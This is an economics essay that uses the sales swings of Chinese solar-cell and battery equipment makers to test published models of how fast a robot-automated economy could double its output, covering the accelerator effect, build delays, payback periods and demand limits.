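If manufacturers replace 10% of their capacity each year and growth slows from 40% to 15%, the term in brackets falls from 0.50 to 0.25. For a given K, this halves sales. If the slowdown happens from one year to the next, K is 40% larger in the second year, so sales fall by 30% instead (1.4 × 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70). If machines also become 10% cheaper, sales fall by 37%.

Toolmakers can therefore lose sales while their customers are still growing quickly, which economists call the accelerator effect. In this example, capacity has to grow by about 26% in the second year to keep machine sales level, or by 30% if machines become 10% cheaper.

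Replacement orders reduce the swing in machine sales. If manufacturers replaced only 2% of capacity a year, the same slowdown would cut sales for a given K by 60% rather than by half. Most machines in a young industry are only a few years old, so few wear out, although a new cell design such as TOPCon can make them obsolete early.

In 2024, battery shipments rose by 26% while sales of battery-making machines fell by 28%. The small slowdown in shipment growth, from 28% in 2023, cannot explain that fall. If capacity had grown at the same rates as shipments, the formula would predict a 10% rise in machine sales in 2024, even with machines 10% cheaper. But manufacturers can also ship more batteries by making fuller use of their existing lines, so capacity growth may have slowed much more than shipment growth.

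World battery capacity was about 0.6 TWh in 2020 and 3.0 TWh in 2025. The table's figures for the years between are estimates based on machine sales, assuming that each year manufacturers replaced 10% of capacity and machines became 10% cheaper.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine sales (billion yuan) | 43.8 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 49.7 | 63.2 |
| Estimated capacity at year end (TWh) | 0.92 | 1.43 | 2.02 | 2.41 | 3.00 |
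| Growth in capacity | 53% | 56% | 41% | 19% | 25% |
| Battery shipments (TWh) | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.23 | 1.55 | 2.28 |
| Shipments as a share of capacity | 63% | 67% | 61% | 64% | 76% |

On these assumptions, capacity growth slowed from 41% in 2023 to 19% in 2024, and manufacturers met the rest of the extra demand by using their factories more fully. The assumed replacement rate makes little difference. At 2% a year, growth would still have slowed, from 42% to 23%.

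The estimate uses the formula to calculate capacity, so it can only show that the formula is consistent with what happened. The last row is a weak independent check, because a badly wrong formula could have given a capacity below shipments. Buying also began to slow earlier than the table suggests, because toolmakers book sales months after they ship the machines.

Solar provides a more independent test of the formula, because separate estimates of cell capacity exist for 2023 to 2025. Capacity rose by 42% in 2024 and fell by 2.5% in 2025. If machines built in one year add capacity in the next, the formula predicts that toolmakers built about 80% fewer machines in 2024 than in 2023. S.C New Energy made 61% fewer units. This is only one company, and its count mixes single furnace tubes with whole machines, but the fall is roughly the size predicted.

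The formula works poorly for solar toolmakers' revenue. World sales of cell and module machines rose 11% in 2024 and fell only 11% in 2025, because toolmakers were still recording revenue from machines ordered during the boom.

These swings give toolmakers a reason to buy more parts and hire temporary staff in a boom rather than build workshops large enough for the busiest year. The same arithmetic applies to the companies that sell them machine tools, so those companies' sales to this industry should swing even more.

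### Was it a self-feeding loop?

The production lines that make solar cells and batteries cannot make furnaces or winders, or the machine tools that shape those machines' parts. They differ in this way from a population of bacteria, in which every new bacterium can divide again.

Toolmakers grew by drawing workers, parts and credit from a much larger economy. World sales of battery machines and of solar cell and module machines came to about 156 billion yuan in 2025, equal to roughly 0.1% of China's GDP. An industry that small can double its workforce without causing a national shortage of engineers. It can also buy motors, steel frames and controllers from suppliers that mostly serve other customers.

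Toolmakers got much of their credit from their customers, who paid in advance. At the end of 2019, S.C New Energy held advance payments worth almost nine-tenths of that year's revenue. The solar manufacturers that made such payments could borrow from state-owned banks, so savings from the rest of the economy helped finance the toolmakers' growth.

The toolmakers' success did feed back into further growth, but through markets and learning. Some of these links are much better documented than others.

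| Link | Evidence | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| New factories bring toolmakers orders and profits | Accounts and order books of Maxwell, S.C New Energy and Lead | Well |
| Toolmakers spend some of that money on better machines | Lead's research spending of about 1.27 billion yuan in nine months of 2024 | Well |
| Machines in use expose faults and speed up redesign | Maxwell's engineers at customers' plants; stackers six times faster in ten years | Well, but mostly by the companies themselves |
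| Better machines make factories cheaper | Falling capital cost per GW, which also had other causes | Partly |
| Cheaper factories raise demand for panels and batteries | Falling product prices, mostly for other reasons | Weakly |
| Panels and batteries help to make more machines | Solar power's 11% share of China's electricity in 2025 | Indirectly |

Cheaper machines alone could not keep such a loop going. Machines account for about 7.5% of the price of a TOPCon cell if the plant runs at full output for seven years, so a 10% cut in machine prices would make cells 0.75% cheaper. Even on the generous assumption that demand rises by 2% for every 1% fall in cell prices, factories would need only 1.5% more capacity. If they normally buy machines for 25% of their capacity each year, toolmakers would sell 6% more machines for one year, too few to make up for the lower price.

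Better products are a stronger link between machine-making and growth. A TOPCon cell with 25.4% efficiency delivers 8% more power than a PERC cell of the same size with 23.5%. A solar farm using TOPCon cells needs less glass, land and wiring per watt, so the new machines save money outside the cell factory too. Faster redesign may therefore have contributed more to growth than lower machine prices, although no study separates the two effects.

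Solar panels can supply the electricity for making more panels. The world's installed solar capacity grew by about 32% a year from 2021 to 2025. If a panel takes a year to generate as much energy as its production used, making the new panels would have used energy equal to a bit under a third of what all panels generated. Solar could in principle have powered its own expansion at that rate, but its factories drew on the whole grid, including coal, so they did not have to wait for their own panels to generate the power.

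### Models of machines that build machines

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that if this loop were complete, a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year with today's production methods. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker. The estimate assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do, including controlling robots, at a competitive cost.

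Today, a country that keeps building factories eventually runs short of people to staff them. If robots can do the work, the economy can make robots as well as machines, and each round of production can go into making more of both.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder's longer account of the method, uses American government tables from 2017 that record what 398 industries buy from one another. In a simplified form, the calculation solves this equation:

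x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every industry's yearly output. Per dollar of that output, A gives the materials and services each industry uses up, D gives the worn-out equipment it must replace, and B gives the machines and buildings it needs. The calculation finds the mix of industries in which every industry can grow at the same rate, g, when all output goes back into production.

Suppose a single industry produces $100 of output a year and uses up $50 of materials and services. It has $60 of machines and buildings, a tenth of which wear out each year. After spending $6 to replace what wears out, it has $44 left for new capital. Its capital grows at 73% a year (44 ÷ 60) and doubles in about eleven months if new machines start producing at once.

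Binder finds that the whole American economy would double in 1.2 years if factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, and in nine months if they never stopped. These figures allow for construction delays and more expensive mining, and assume that a robot body costs $30,000. If people consume part of the output, the doubling times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years under one set of assumptions about saving. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* also cites earlier work with results in the same range, including *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 study by Davidson and Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought.

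A real economy would start more slowly, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, machinery and metals double within months, while electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the main sectors. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The machine tools needed for the first robots and automated factories would also be scarce.

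*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers production methods designed for robots, without offices or other costs of employing people, and reaches doubling times of four to eight months. At such speeds, the delay between making a machine and putting it to use becomes important. If capital would grow at rate k without delays, and each new machine takes τ years to start work, the actual growth rate g satisfies:

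g = k × e^(−gτ)

If k is 1 and there are no delays, capital doubles in about eight months. A half-year delay raises the doubling time to twelve months, and a one-year delay raises it to fifteen. A delay of about a year is realistic for batteries today, given how long Chinese toolmakers take to build and install a battery machine. CECEP's schedule for its solar cell plant suggests that a shorter delay is possible when the process is familiar.

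*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* leaves order backlogs out of these delays, because a long queue does not mean each machine takes long to build. That makes sense for an economy whose industries have already grown in the right proportions, but during a sudden boom the queue is part of how long a factory has to wait. The time to acceptance can also overstate the delay, since a line may start producing before the customer signs it off.

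### Returns, demand shocks and solar as a precedent

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates growth from the financial return on robots. If a robot quickly earns enough to pay for another, and factory construction is not a bottleneck, the number of robots could double within months. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

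A short payback time may not lead to equally fast growth, as solar manufacturing in the 2000s shows. Chinese manufacturers typically earned back the price of an imported cell line in less than a year. If they had spent all those earnings on more lines at the same price, their capacity would have at least doubled every year. But world solar capacity took 1.7 years to double, even though manufacturers also borrowed heavily. Growth was slower because purified silicon was scarce, new plants took time to build, and the high returns disappeared once there were too many panels. The return on a robot would also fall as more robots competed for the same work.

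*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses biology to suggest how high the eventual limit on growth might be. Duckweed can double its mass in less than two days, but it needs only simple nutrients and light from outside to copy itself, whereas a solar production line depends on hundreds of other companies. The comparison is more relevant to very advanced technology than to any industry that exists today.

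*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from the growth of real industries, using cases in which a war suddenly raised demand. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in synthetic rubber production reached 4.65-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple was 1.4 to 2.2 times as high after the shock. A similar shock to robot production today could cut doubling times to 10–16 months for mature types such as robotic arms, and to 5–8 months for four-legged robots.

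The time needed to build factories limits such an expansion for the first year or two. Denain and Rivière report that a factory usually takes ten to twelve months to build in China, and sometimes as little as six to nine, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. The next limit is the supply of parts. A humanoid robot needs many precision reducers, which are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast rotation into slower, stronger movement. World production of the scarcest types was enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number built in 2025.

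Denain and Rivière cite Chinese solar and battery manufacturers as a precedent for expanding the supply of reducers, and consider a 10- to 30-fold increase in output by 2030 plausible if demand surges. Like those manufacturers, Chinese reducer makers accept low margins, invest aggressively, and work close to their suppliers and customers. The comparison partly holds. Chinese makers of solar and battery machines expanded quickly in such clusters, but they still import many of their most precise parts, and a reducer is more like one of those parts than a complete production line.

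Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* notes that solar costs fell by 20% with every doubling of production, and applies the same rate to humanoid robots, which cost about $100,000 each when perhaps 10,000 are made a year. Seven doublings would bring the price down to about $21,000, with 1.3 million robots made a year.

The cost of solar cell plants fell faster than that. World cell output grew from about 4 GW in 2007 to 605 GW in 2024, just over seven doublings, while plant cost per GW fell about 26-fold, or about 36% per doubling. That is near the top of the 5–40% range that Todd gives for other industries. But part of the fall came from larger, more efficient cells and the move to cheaper factory buildings in China, and similar savings may not be possible for robot factories.

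### Fast supply and limited demand

The history of Chinese toolmakers supports the view that machine supply can expand within a year or two when customers are ready to pay. Sales of battery machines more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, and sales of solar machines more than tripled between 2020 and 2023, from 32.8 billion to 109.9 billion yuan. Sales of machines for making TOPCon solar cells must have grown even faster, since TOPCon shipments rose about 4.4-fold a year from 2021 to 2024. That is close to the wartime growth rate for synthetic rubber, although many TOPCon manufacturers converted existing lines.

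Prices and margins also suggest that toolmakers kept up with demand. If machines had been very scarce in the boom years, toolmakers could have charged much more for them. Maxwell shipped almost five times as many printing lines in 2017 as in 2015, but the price of printing capacity rose by only about 5%. Lead's gross margin on battery machines was almost the same in the slump of 2024 as in 2023.

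Toolmakers could expand so fast partly because they mainly design machines and assemble them from bought parts, which requires floor space and trained people more than expensive plants. Their growth is therefore a poor guide to industries such as chipmaking or electricity, where a company has to spend years and large sums before it can produce more. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* similarly objected that the complex supply chain for advanced chips might not respond quickly to higher spending. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the necessary capital to be a likely bottleneck, but had not yet studied them in detail.

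A small sector can also grow quickly while the economy around it does not. China generated 4.8% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, a rate that would double output in about 15 years. Its generating capacity grew much faster, by 13% a year from 2021 to 2025, and solar panels provided most of the increase. But panels produce nothing at night and less under cloud, so a gigawatt of solar capacity generates less electricity than a gigawatt of coal or nuclear capacity.

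This pattern fits the early part of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, in which machinery grows far faster than electricity. It doesn't test the later part, when the whole economy speeds up, because China's toolmakers never became large enough to strain the supply of power, steel or workers. Binder could not find reliable tables for China, so the calculations contain no Chinese data. Binder would expect somewhat faster growth in China than in the United States, since China uses more labour and less capital for the same output.

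Both booms ended for lack of demand, well before toolmakers reached a physical limit. China's solar association did not expect domestic demand to absorb the glut of solar cells soon. PVTIME's *180-240GW in 2026! CPIA’s Wang Bohua Reviews 2021-2025 PV Industry, Forecasts 2026-2030* describes a short-term correction before a steady recovery, and an industry turning away from expansion. The growth rates of the boom years may therefore understate how fast toolmakers could have expanded with unlimited orders.

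This limit largely doesn't apply in models of a fully automated economy, because the factories' main customers are other factories. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader objected that people must eventually want what the factories make, and asked who would buy a car every other day. Another reader replied that governments or companies might keep building to win an arms race. Binder also expects competition to make countries and companies reinvest most of their output.

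Chinese solar manufacturing provides some evidence for both sides of this argument. Competing companies and local governments kept building factories until the world had 523 GW more cell capacity than it needed in 2024, so investors can expand far beyond demand. But manufacturers cut their machine orders sharply once cells sold at a loss. A government that wanted factories for military reasons might keep ordering machines at that point, while a private investor who relies on selling the output would probably stop.

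Machine tools would be a better test of self-feeding growth than solar cells or batteries, because a factory can use them to make parts for more machine tools. Chinese makers of solar and battery equipment did not have to wait for machine tools to multiply this way, because they needed relatively few and could import the best ones from established makers. If every industry tried to double its machinery at the same time, those imports would run short, and machine-tool makers would first have to use much of their output to expand their own factories.
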